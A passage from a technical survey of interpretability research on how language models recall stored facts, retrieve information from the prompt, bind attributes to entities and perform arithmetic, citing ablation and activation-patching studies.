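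The measure in the five-layer test was also broad. For each subject, the researchers collected words from related Wikipedia passages and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were close in meaning to any of them. For Michael Jordan, "Chicago" could count as much as "basketball". A model could lose many of these related words and still keep the one fact needed to complete the prompt.

Even within one model, there may be no single route for retrieving a fact. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg used repeated patching to look for the smallest set of layers that could turn the representation of an entity into a given attribute. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, these sets often skipped layers, and the process was redundant. This redundancy could explain why severing a few layers and silencing a block of them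 give such different results.

The relation side of the lookup is also spread across many neurons. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) identified neurons tied to particular relations and found that switching off more of them made more facts fail, though the number of neurons a fact depended on varied widely. A result from one ablation size is therefore hard to interpret alone, because a fact that survives the loss of 100 neurons may fail after the loss of 1,000.

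### How a model registers that it knows a name

The attention heads at the token "of" output some mixture of values even when the name before it is invented, so a model that can decline to answer must have some other signal that it has no fact stored about that name.

Ferrando, Obeso, Rajamanoharan and Nanda searched for that signal in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They sorted athletes, films, cities and songs by whether Google's Gemma 2 models could recall facts about them, then looked for sparse autoencoder features that separated the two groups. Some features responded to known entities of all four types, and others to unknown ones. Adding the direction of an "unknown" feature made the chat model refuse questions about entities it knew, while adding a "known" direction made it invent facts about entities it didn't know. The intervention also changed how strongly the heads that extract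 attributes attended to the entity's name, so the signal seems to regulate the lookup as well as the wording of the reply.

Lindsey and colleagues found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers activated the known-answer features during the Batkin question, the model answered that he plays chess.

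The mechanism can also fail without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model could not recall a correct title. The network can represent familiarity with an entity separately from particular facts about it.

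The choice of prompts affects what a comparison isolates. If an analyst compares Michael Jordan with Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the two runs differ in the familiarity signal, the refusal that depends on it, and the fact about basketball. A feature that distinguishes Jordan from Batkin may therefore help trigger the lookup without encoding anything about sport. Comparing Jordan with a famous baseball player removes most of the first two differences.

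### Whether the lookup has readable steps

Once an analyst knows which MLP layers turn "Michael Jordan" into "basketball", the next question is how those layers do it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to answer this in *Fact Finding*, a 2023 series of posts on how Pythia 2.8B, an open model, recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes. Using ablations, they isolated five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons that could look up the sport from the two tokens of a name. They couldn't explain the algorithm inside those layers, and they argue in one post that there may be no explanation of the kind they wanted.

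The post first defines pure memorisation as a task in which the examples already seen don't help with new ones, beyond showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing LeBron James's team doesn't help anyone guess Donovan Mitchell's. The post then distinguishes "microfeatures", which pick out a single example or a few very similar ones, from "macrofeatures", which many examples share. "The name is Michael Jordan" is a microfeature, and "the first name is George" is a macrofeature.

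In a pure memorisation task, no macrofeature available before the lookup helps to predict the answer. If one did, a learner could use it to generalise, and the task would not be pure memorisation. The network may still represent the first name, but this doesn't explain how it finds the sport. The states that determine the answer can only be combinations of microfeatures with no simpler description.

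A small invented network shows what this would look like. Each number below is what a neuron adds to the score for basketball minus the score for baseball:

| Athlete | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeBron James | 3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | basketball |
| Michael Jordan | −1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | basketball |
| Aaron Judge | 1 | −2 | −2 | −3 | baseball |
| Babe Ruth | −2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | baseball |

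The neurons' outputs add up to the right sport for all four athletes, even though each neuron alone points to the wrong sport for at least one of them. Neuron 1, for example, pushes the answer towards basketball for both James and Judge, who have nothing relevant in common. The only complete description of that neuron is its column of numbers. Training has found columns that happen to add up correctly, and the DeepMind team argues that a pure lookup in a real network would work the same way on a larger scale.

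The conclusion follows almost directly from the definition, so the argument depends on how close real facts come to pure memorisation. The team concede that their own task isn't pure memorisation, since the last token of a name alone predicts the sport better than an uninformed guess, and the name's origin may also help. They compare this with English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but a speaker has to memorise "children". Rules of thumb like these could leave readable features in the network, though the exceptions would still need a lookup table.

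Three years later, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic reached a more hopeful result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026). Earlier work had usually described a neuron by the texts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap instead used the Jacobian lens (J-lens) to translate the vector a neuron adds to the stream into words. They tested these readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap therefore describe facts as distributed but still readable.

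Two of their other results support this. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Its output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it reasonable to compare contributions from different depths. Neurons that behaved like those in the table above should produce outputs that look like arbitrary votes, so finding related concepts is evidence that neurons in a real model behave differently, at least for ordinary facts.

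They are weaker evidence about how the network selects a fact. In one of Shone and Dunlap's examples, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the fourth Gospel's author. The neuron's activation is the product of a gate and a second factor that can be negative. The gate is open only when the product is negative, so the neuron subtracts its vector, which raises "John". An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name.

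An analyst can therefore read what this neuron returns without learning why a password cracker and a Gospel both activate it. The DeepMind argument was about that earlier step, in which the input selects the neuron. It explicitly excludes features that arise after the lookup, such as "plays basketball", because the network has them only once it has found the answer. On this reading the two results are compatible, because an analyst may be able to interpret what a lookup writes even if nothing shorter than a list of cases describes what triggers it.

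Arbitrary pairings of names and numbers would give a sharper test, because they lack the related concepts that real facts have, such as a basketball player's league, team and city. If neurons that recall such pairings also added meaningful intermediate concepts, that would undermine the DeepMind argument. If they didn't, the readability that Shone and Dunlap found would depend on the structure of ordinary knowledge and might not extend to memorisation in general.

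Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, a complete account may also involve too many neurons to be practical. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the number of neurons needed to keep a model's predictions nearly unchanged rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest.

### What storage requires

Another way to find out what a lookup must contain is to build one. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, worked out weights that store a chosen set of facts, without training. They treat a set of facts as a function $f$ from keys to values, where each key $i$ has a vector $k_i$ and each value $j$ has a vector $v_j$. An MLP $g$ stores the set if, for every key and every wrong value $j$,

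$$g(k_i) \cdot v_{f(i)} > g(k_i) \cdot v_j$$

The MLP's output has to score higher with the right value than with any other, but it doesn't have to equal the right value's vector, and sometimes it shouldn't. Dugan and colleagues describe two values that point in the same direction, one twice as long as the other, such as $v_1 = (1,0)$ and $v_2 = (2,0)$. If the MLP outputs $v_1$ itself, the scores are 1 and 2, so the model picks the wrong value. The best output for the first value is $(-1,0)$, which gives scores of −1 and −2. An analyst who expected the stored content to resemble the answer's vector would misread this output.

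A network that can store any assignment of $V$ possible values to $K$ keys needs at least $K \log_2 V$ bits, because there are $V^K$ such assignments. For 1,500 athletes and three sports, that is $1{,}500 \times 1.58$, or about 2,400 bits. The five layers in Pythia have about 50,000 neurons, each with many weights, so they have room for far more. Those layers also process every other name and phrase the model has learned, which helps explain why a fact about one athlete is hard to separate from everything else.

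In their construction, an encoder turns each key into a short code, and a linear decoder expands the code into an output that selects the right value. The number of parameters it needs grows with the number of facts at the same rate as in MLPs trained on the facts, and it needs 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than an earlier construction. The short codes can come from general-purpose compression, so efficient storage doesn't require intermediate states that mean anything to a person. This lends some support to the DeepMind argument. It shows that trained language models could use such codes with no obvious loss of efficiency, though not that they do.

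Building the memory also changes the editing problem, because the experimenter knows where the facts are. In one-layer transformers, Dugan and colleagues replaced the whole fact-storing MLP with another that held new facts. The model gave the new answers accurately, and its loss on unrelated tokens rose by only about 3%. When they changed a tenth of the facts, swapping the MLP scored twice as high as the best of the existing weight-editing methods they compared, which included ROME, but a large language model has no separate fact-storing part to swap.

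The constructions discussed so far put the facts in the MLP. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, show that a network can put them somewhere else. In their account, the vector for each subject already contains all its answers, added together. The MLP only selects the one that the relation asks for. If Michael Jordan were a single token, its embedding would be roughly

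$$s_{\text{Jordan}} \approx A_{\text{sport}}(\text{basketball}) + A_{\text{city}}(\text{Chicago}) + \dots$$

where each relation has its own map $A$, so that the parts stay separable. The relation "plays the sport of" then lets the first part through and suppresses the others. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the length of the vectors needs to grow only with the number of relations times the logarithm of the number of subjects. Doubling the number of subjects adds a fixed number of dimensions. The total number of parameters is about the same as in other designs, because every subject still needs its own vector. The facts have moved from the MLP into the embedding table.

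The researchers trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects to see whether training finds this solution. With 16 relations, networks that could learn their embeddings reached perfect recall at 128 dimensions, the smallest size to do so for every number of relations. Networks with embeddings frozen at random values needed at least 512. The strongest evidence came from a transfer test, in which the researchers froze a trained network, invented new random facts, and wrote them into the subject embeddings using the linear structure they had found. The old MLP answered many questions about the new facts without further training, which it could not have done if it had only stored a table of the old facts.

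In networks that were too small, between 78% and 84% of the errors gave another attribute of the right subject, as if the model had answered "Chicago" when asked for a sport. The rate expected by chance is 0.37%. When accuracy was matched at about 0.57, such errors made up 84% of all errors in networks with learned embeddings and 39% in networks with frozen ones. The pattern of wrong answers can therefore help distinguish the two kinds of storage before anyone examines the network's internals.

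For pretrained models, the evidence is only correlational. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the answer's first token from the residual stream at the subject's last token. On facts drawn from Wikipedia that the models already knew, the probes ranked the right token first 53% to 55% of the time, against 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. Accuracy peaked about three quarters of the way through the network. Attention heads in earlier layers can't read information that appears only later, so some of it may arrive too late to help with the answer.

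The geometric account also leaves out the hardest part of the Michael Jordan example, which is recognising the name. In the one-layer experiments, each subject has its own token and row in the embedding table. "Michael Jordan" has no such row, because both of its tokens occur in other names. Some earlier layers must first recognise the pair and produce a vector that serves as its embedding. Selecting "basketball" from that vector could be a simple, general operation that an analyst can describe once for every athlete. Producing the vector from the two name tokens would still be closer to a table lookup, with a separate entry for each person the model has learned about.

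## Tracing retrieval from the text in the prompt

When the answer to a question is in the prompt rather than stored in the weights, the analyst can see which tokens contain it. Only attention heads can move information from those tokens to the end of the prompt, so the analyst can limit the search to the heads. The analyst still has to find which heads retrieve the answer, which signal directs them to the right token, and what information they move.

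### Induction heads

The simplest known lookup of this kind completes a repeated pattern. Given the words "plum seven oak plum", a model with an induction head tends to predict "seven", because "seven" followed "plum" the first time. Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in two-layer models without MLP layers.

The lookup takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token to the position after it:

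| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | plum | seven | oak | plum |
| Added by the earlier head | nothing | "follows plum" | "follows seven" | "follows oak" |

At position 4, the induction head turns "plum" into a query that matches the key "follows plum". Only position 2 has this key, which serves as the address. If the scaled score is 5 there and 0 at the other three positions, position 2 receives 148/151, or 98%, of the attention. Its value vector carries the content, "seven", so the logit of "seven" rises. A one-layer model can't do this because it has no earlier head to write the address. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

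*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must raise that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, the model can't recall the sequence from its weights. Olsson and colleagues also argue that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, by which they mean that a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones. Ablations provide strong causal evidence for this in small attention-only models, but the evidence for large models is mainly correlational. The heads appear during the same short stretch of training in which in-context learning suddenly improves.

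Large models can also copy whole words, even when a word spans several tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found "concept-level" induction heads that do this and that matter for tasks such as translating single words. When the researchers ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. Scoring only exact matches would count these paraphrases as failed retrieval, even though the models had retrieved the meaning.

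### Retrieval heads

An induction head needs the current token to have occurred before. A question about a long document may share few words with the passage that answers it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that handle this case. They hid a sentence (the needle) about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park in a long unrelated text, then asked the model about it. A head earns credit for a needle token if the model is writing that token and the head's largest attention weight falls on its copy in the needle. The head's score is

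$$\text{score}_h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where $k$ is the set of needle tokens and $g_h$ the set that the head copied. A head that copies three tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.3.

Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model and counted a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. Between 3% and 6% of heads qualified, and 45% to 73% scored zero. The threshold is a convention. *From Interpretability to Performance*, a 2026 study that used retrieval heads in training, kept 0.1 for Llama-3.1 but lowered it to 0.05 for Qwen3 and Olmo-3. The share of heads that qualify therefore isn't directly comparable across papers.

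When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50. Masking random heads lowered scores much less. With only the strongest heads masked, models returned part of the needle, and with more masked, they output a made-up answer. Masking these heads hardly affected performance on questions that the models answered directly from their weights.

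Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, repeated the masking test with a random five-character passphrase as the needle:

| Model | Heads masked | No masking | Retrieval heads masked | Random other heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 87 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

Bayram mainly studied rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which most current open models use to encode word order. RoPE rotates parts of each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Some dimensions rotate quickly and others slowly, and the slow ones can still distinguish positions thousands of tokens apart. In OLMo-2, Bayram set the 16 slowest of a head's 128 dimensions to zero, one head at a time, and accuracy stayed at 1.00. Zeroing them in the 30 strongest retrieval heads at once lowered accuracy to 0.885. Zeroing the 32 slowest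 dimensions per head lowered it to 0.175, while zeroing 32 random dimensions left it at 0.98. Zeroing the 16 slowest dimensions in other heads from the same layers had no effect.

A single head may contribute even if masking it doesn't lower accuracy, because a model that solves every example has some margin to lose before it makes errors. The same ceiling could hide damage from masking random heads, which is visible on harder tasks. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) masked heads in a vision-language model that answers questions about long documents. Masking retrieval heads lowered its score from 48.2% to 5.7%, but masking random heads also lowered it, to 32.2%. The evidence that retrieval heads have a specialised role is therefore the difference between the two drops, 42.5 points and 16 points.

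An intervention can also miss an effect by covering too few heads. In Qwen2.5-14B, zeroing slow dimensions in 30% of the detected retrieval heads reduced accuracy by 0.045, while zeroing them in all the detected heads reduced it by 0.975. The list of heads also depends on the detector. Bayram's quick detector records where attention peaks just before the answer, and a stricter one follows attention while the model writes the answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, their lists overlapped by only 22%. In Mistral-7B, zeroing slow dimensions in the control heads also destroyed recall when the quick detector had chosen the groups, but not when the stricter one had. The quick detector had probably left real retrieval heads among the controls. Most of these later runs used a single random seed, and all used the passphrase task.

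### Lookups during written reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can spread its lookups over hundreds of tokens. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) studied this by having Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B count records of cities and their scores scattered through a passage of about 10,000 tokens in the prompt.

When the models answered directly, some heads at the answer position spread their attention over many records. Shan and colleagues call this broad retrieval and score it as

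$$B_h = \frac{M_h\, e^{H_h}}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of records, $M_h$ is the share of the head's attention that falls on them, and $H_h$ is the entropy of how it divides that share. The term $e^{H_h}$ acts as the effective number of records attended to. A head that spreads 0.6 of its attention evenly over ten records scores 0.6, and one that puts the same 0.6 on a single record scores 0.06. When the models listed the records first, other heads attended mainly to the record about to be written. The score for this targeted retrieval is the attention on that record.

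Ablations supported both roles. Removing the broad heads changed the direct answer by 54.5% of the true count in Qwen and 24.7% in Gemma, compared with 4.0% and 6.0% for random heads from the same layers. Removing the targeted heads raised the failure rate on the next record by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, compared with 10 and 6.7 for random heads. The failure rate on the final count rose by 100 points in both models, but removing random heads also raised it, by 36.7 and 56.7 points. Small disturbances have many chances to cause an error in a long list, so the next-record result is better evidence of a specific lookup.

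To find out what selects the next record, Shan and colleagues copied activations from one item in an unnumbered list to the item before it. If the activations from the fourth item replaced those at the third, the model should skip the fourth record and write the fifth. Qwen skipped ahead in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21, compared with 0 and 2 when an item received its own activations. The address could be a running count, such as "four done", or the last record itself, as in an induction head. The copied activations carried both, so the experiment doesn't show which one the model uses.

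The models' final answers depended on the list they had written. Erasing the activations at the original records left accuracy unchanged, at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma, while erasing those at the list reduced it to 1% and 15%. An analyst who searched only the original passage for the source of the final number would miss the last lookup.

### Attention weight and information moved

An attention map displays how much weight a head gives to each earlier position. To see what the head fetched, the analyst also needs the value vectors. Leaving out the final rescaling, the amount that source position $s$ adds directly to the logit of a token with output vector $w$ is

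$$a_{t,s}\,(w \cdot W_O v_s)$$

Suppose a head is helping to produce "Dolores", the name of the park, with these invented numbers:

| Source token | Attention weight | $w \cdot W_O v_s$ | Added to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the prompt | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| "Dolores" | 0.20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| "Francisco" | 0.10 | 4 | 0.4 |

The attention map shows the head putting most of its weight on the first token, even though that token adds nothing to the answer. Many heads do this, and Wu and colleagues saw it in retrieval heads when a model made up its answer.

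The stream at a position also contains more than the word at that position. In the induction example, position 2 holds both "seven" and "follows plum", and a head that attends to it could move either. Elhage and colleagues suggest running the model twice to separate where a head attends from what it moves. The first run records the attention weights, and the second holds them fixed, so any change in the output must come through the values. They also found that this separation causes errors in one-layer models. A head that helps to complete "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" also raises the probability of "keep in bay", because it moves the same content from "keep" whether it attends from "in" or "at".

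Several attention heads may each retrieve part of the same passage. In Wu and colleagues' example, some heads were active on the words about the sandwich and others on the words about the park. The heads' outputs are added together, so an analyst who examines only the head with the brightest attention map can miss most of the retrieved content.

Information can also take several routes between positions. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) asked a model which of several boxes held an item. Preventing the last token from attending to the item's name in the question reduced accuracy from 98% to 37%. Also blocking attention to the token after the name reduced it to 8%, although blocking attention to that token alone lowered accuracy by just one percentage point. Some of the information had evidently spread to the neighbouring token, which served as a partial backup.

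### Binding an attribute to its entity

If a prompt mentions a green square and a blue circle, the model needs some internal link between "green" and "square" to answer "What colour is the square?" This link is called binding, and the model has to create it while reading the prompt, because either colour could have gone with either shape.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that the model adds a marker, which they call a binding ID, to both members of each pair. If $f_A(a)$ represents an attribute such as "green" and $f_E(e)$ an entity such as "square", the activations for pair $k$ are

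$$Z_A = f_A(a) + b_A(k), \qquad Z_E = f_E(e) + b_E(k)$$

The vectors $b_A(k)$ and $b_E(k)$ depend on the pair's number, not on the words in it. "Green" and "square" both carry ID 0, while "blue" and "circle" carry ID 1. A question about the square leads the model to ID 0 and then to the colour with the same ID.

This account predicts that exchanging only the markers on the colours will make the model call the square blue. Feng and Steinhardt ran their main test on a similar task, in which Alice lives in the capital of one country and Bob in that of another. Averaging over 500 samples, they estimated the difference between the two IDs. They then added it to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's, which exchanges the IDs and leaves the countries in place. The table gives accuracy, judged by the original text, in a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters:

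| IDs exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Those on the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Those on the people | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last row is the most convincing, because two interventions that each ruin the answers cancel out when combined. General damage to the activations would not do that. Random vectors of the same length also left accuracy at 0.97 or above.

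Binding IDs carry over between tasks to some extent. On a version with three people, IDs estimated from that same task gave an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for IDs estimated from coloured shapes and 0.47 for those from short biographies. Chance is 0.33. Feng and Steinhardt also describe a question-answering task in which the model links attribute and entity directly, without binding IDs.

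Moving two IDs close together left the model unable to tell the pairs apart, and accuracy fell to about 50%. This matters little in a prompt with two pairs but could become a problem in a long list.

### Why position fails in a long list

Several earlier studies had concluded that models find a bound item by its place in the list, as in "the second pair". Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this on lists of up to 20 groups and found two further mechanisms. They separated the three with pairs of prompts such as these:

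| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Counterfactual | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

They copied the residual stream at the last token from the counterfactual run into the original run, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. Each mechanism then predicts a different reply:

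- The positional mechanism carries "second group", so the model should answer "jam".
- The lexical mechanism carries "Ann", who loves ale in the original list, so the model should answer "ale".
- The reflexive mechanism carries a pointer to the word "pie", so the model should answer "pie".

If the patch has no effect, the answer stays "tea".

The reflexive mechanism is useful for questions like "Who loves tea?" In the text, "Tim" comes before "tea", so the activations at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, and a query for "the person with tea" would find no matching key there. But the position of "tea" can receive a pointer back to "Tim". When "tea" occurs again in the question, the model retrieves this pointer and follows it to the name.

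The patch could also have produced "pie" by carrying the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the counterfactual answer to "cod", which doesn't occur in the original list. Patching at the same layer did not make the model answer "cod", as expected if the patch carried a pointer to a word missing from the list. Patching one layer later did, because by then the model had retrieved the word itself.

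The positional mechanism controlled the answer at the start and end of a 20-group list, but explained only about 20% of the replies in the middle. Many of the other replies there were items from neighbouring groups, which suggests that the model located the right group only approximately. This may be because the activations for the middle groups overlapped, while those for the first and last groups were easy to tell apart. The overlap grew with the length of the list. The other two mechanisms compensate for this. The lexical mechanism mattered most when the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive mechanism when it came first.

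The researchers combined all three in a formula for the score of group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three signals select. The positional signal is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ depends on $i_P$ and is greatest in the middle of the list. The other two signals each favour a single group, with weights that vary along the list. The formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's output distribution, where 1 means identical. A version that used one exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. These comparisons used averages over 150 patched runs for each combination of positions, so the formula may fit a single prompt less well.

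The general pattern held in nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine were tested on two of the ten tasks, and two of the smaller models were tested on all ten. Adding up to 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups weakened the lexical signal and blurred the positional one further. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this could help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

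### Lookbacks

In the stories about two characters and their drinks, the model found the right drink by matching a pointer at the end of the prompt with an address beside the drink. Prakash and colleagues call this pattern a lookback. A lookback needs two copies of the same reference, whereas an induction head needs only one because the repeated word in the text already serves as the pointer.

Fetching the drink takes two lookbacks. The activations at the word "coffee" also contain the order numbers of the character, the container and the drink. The question supplies matching numbers for the character and container. The first lookback uses them to fetch the drink's order number, and the second uses that number to fetch "coffee". Both go from the final token to the word "coffee", so an attention map would show the same link twice without showing that each lookback fetches different information.

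Testing for a lookback is awkward because the reference exists in two copies, an address and a pointer. When Prakash and colleagues swapped the order numbers at the characters and containers, both copies changed together and still matched, so the answer stayed the same. The model named the other drink only when they also froze the activations at the drinks, which hold the address.

They met the opposite problem when they added a sentence stating whether one character could see what the other did. They took activations from a story where the character could see this and patched them into a story where the character could not. Patching the sentence changed the answer between layers 10 and 23, and patching the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, neither patch alone changed the answer, so the information seemed to have vanished. Patching both places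 together changed the answer at every layer from 10 onwards, which suggests that each single patch had left the address and pointer mismatched, with one new and the other old.

Prakash and colleagues are less certain about what this visibility lookback returns. Their results are consistent with it returning an order number for the character being watched, but the stories have only two characters, so many other signals would identify the same character. Stories with three or more characters could distinguish these possibilities.

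## Tracing symbolic operations on variables and numbers

A language model that completes "36 + 59 =" with "95" may have retrieved the sum from memory or calculated it. Perfect test accuracy can't distinguish the two, because a model could achieve it with a stored table of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

Showing that a network performs an operation internally, such as adding 36 and 59, takes three kinds of evidence. The inputs must be separable, so that an experimenter can change the network's representation of 36 without changing that of 59. The operator must be reusable, meaning that the same components perform it on other numbers and preferably in other tasks. Finally, swapping an input or the operator must give the result that the rule predicts. Replacing 36 with 16 should change the answer from 95 to 75, and replacing addition with multiplication in the original problem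 should change it to 2,124. The prediction has to be exact because an intervention that merely damages the network will also change its answers.

### Following a variable to its value

In the program "a = 5, b = a", finding the value of b means going from b to a and from a to 5. Programmers call this dereferencing. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on this task alone. Each program had 16 assignments and a last line that named the variable to look up. The chain to its value had one to four steps, and the other assignments were distractors. The model learned in three stages:

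| Training steps | Accuracy | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 800 | About 12% | Answers with a digit, almost at random |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | Rises to 56% | Favours the number on the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | Rises to over 99.9% | Handles chains of every length |

In the middle stage, the model got more than half the programs right without dereferencing. The program generator favoured long chains, so the number at the start of a chain tended to be near the top of the program. Relying on this pattern worked best on the longest chains, where a tester might have expected dereferencing to be most needed.

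To trace the mechanism in the finished model, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain, say from 5 to 7, and patched activations from the changed run into the original one. Wherever a patch made the model answer "7", that position carried the value. When the answer wasn't on an early line, the position where patching worked moved from the number itself to the "a" in "b = a" and then to the final line. Because the query comes last, the vectors in the earlier lines can't depend on it, so the value moves forward along the chain whatever the question is. A person would probably start at b and work backwards.

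One attention head in layer 8 served both the second and third steps of a chain, which is some evidence of a reusable operator. The inputs were also separable, with 10 directions in the residual stream encoding numbers and 26 encoding variable names. Swapping only the number directions gave the predicted answer 92% of the time, and swapping only the name directions gave it 87% of the time.

The trained model kept using the shortcut. When a chain of several steps began on line 1, the model's earliest layers moved the number straight to the end of the program, and the slower mechanism took over only where the shortcut would fail. The model's near-perfect score therefore reflects two different methods. This explanation is incomplete, because in some four-step programs patching could trace the value only partway along the chain.

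### Three accounts of 36 + 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths. One approximates the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a result near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a result ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The model finds the last digit by looking it up in a memorised table of one-digit sums, and it also uses this table outside arithmetic exercises. The same feature for "6 plus 9" was active in a list of academic references, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998, which matches the last digit of 9 plus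 9.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. In three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, they found that the activation for a number $a$ is close to a fixed linear map of

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

Each period $T$ works like a clock face with $T$ hours, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. To add 36 and 59 on a ten-hour clock, where each hour spans 36°, 36 is placed at hour 6 (216°) and 59 at hour 9 (324°). The angles sum to 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, or hour 5. On a hundred-hour clock, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which sum to 342°, or hour 95. The hundred-hour clock would be enough if it were exact, but its neighbouring hours are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94. Beckmann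 and Queloz describe the same problem in a small network that adds on clocks, where a single clock gives neighbouring answers almost the same score. Combining several clocks removes the ambiguity.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested a formula for how a model represents numbers by using it to calculate one number's vector, then patching that vector into a prompt that contained a different number. In GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, this raised the logit of the predicted sum by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial formula. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carried the two numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 built the representation of the sum, and later MLP layers turned it into an answer.

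They couldn't isolate the step that adds the angles. They suspect that the model uses the identity $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$, but this requires products, and a neuron's input is only a weighted sum. *Assign and Add* (2026) suggests how a model could get these products. In a small transformer trained on arithmetic, it found that the inputs to the neurons that do the addition closely match $\cos x + \cos y$, with some shifts in the angles. Squaring that expression produces the term $2\cos x \cos y$, which equals $\cos(x+y) + \cos(x-y)$. Neurons don't compute exact squares, but other curved functions can produce similar products.

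Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion about mostly the same models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They found that about 200 neurons per layer in the middle and later layers were enough for most of the arithmetic, and that most of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One neuron in Llama3-8B, for example, is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180. No single rule like this determines the answer, but each makes the correct number more likely. They call the combination a "bag of heuristics".

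An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one pattern, but the criterion was fairly loose, requiring only a 60% overlap between the expected and actual prompts. The ablations are more persuasive. Switching off the neurons for one pattern reduced accuracy more on prompts that fit the pattern than on prompts that didn't. Removing 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match each prompt, brought the accuracy of Pythia-6.9B close to zero at every stage of training the researchers tested. The heuristics developed gradually, whereas the dereferencing model developed in sudden jumps.

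### Whether the accounts conflict

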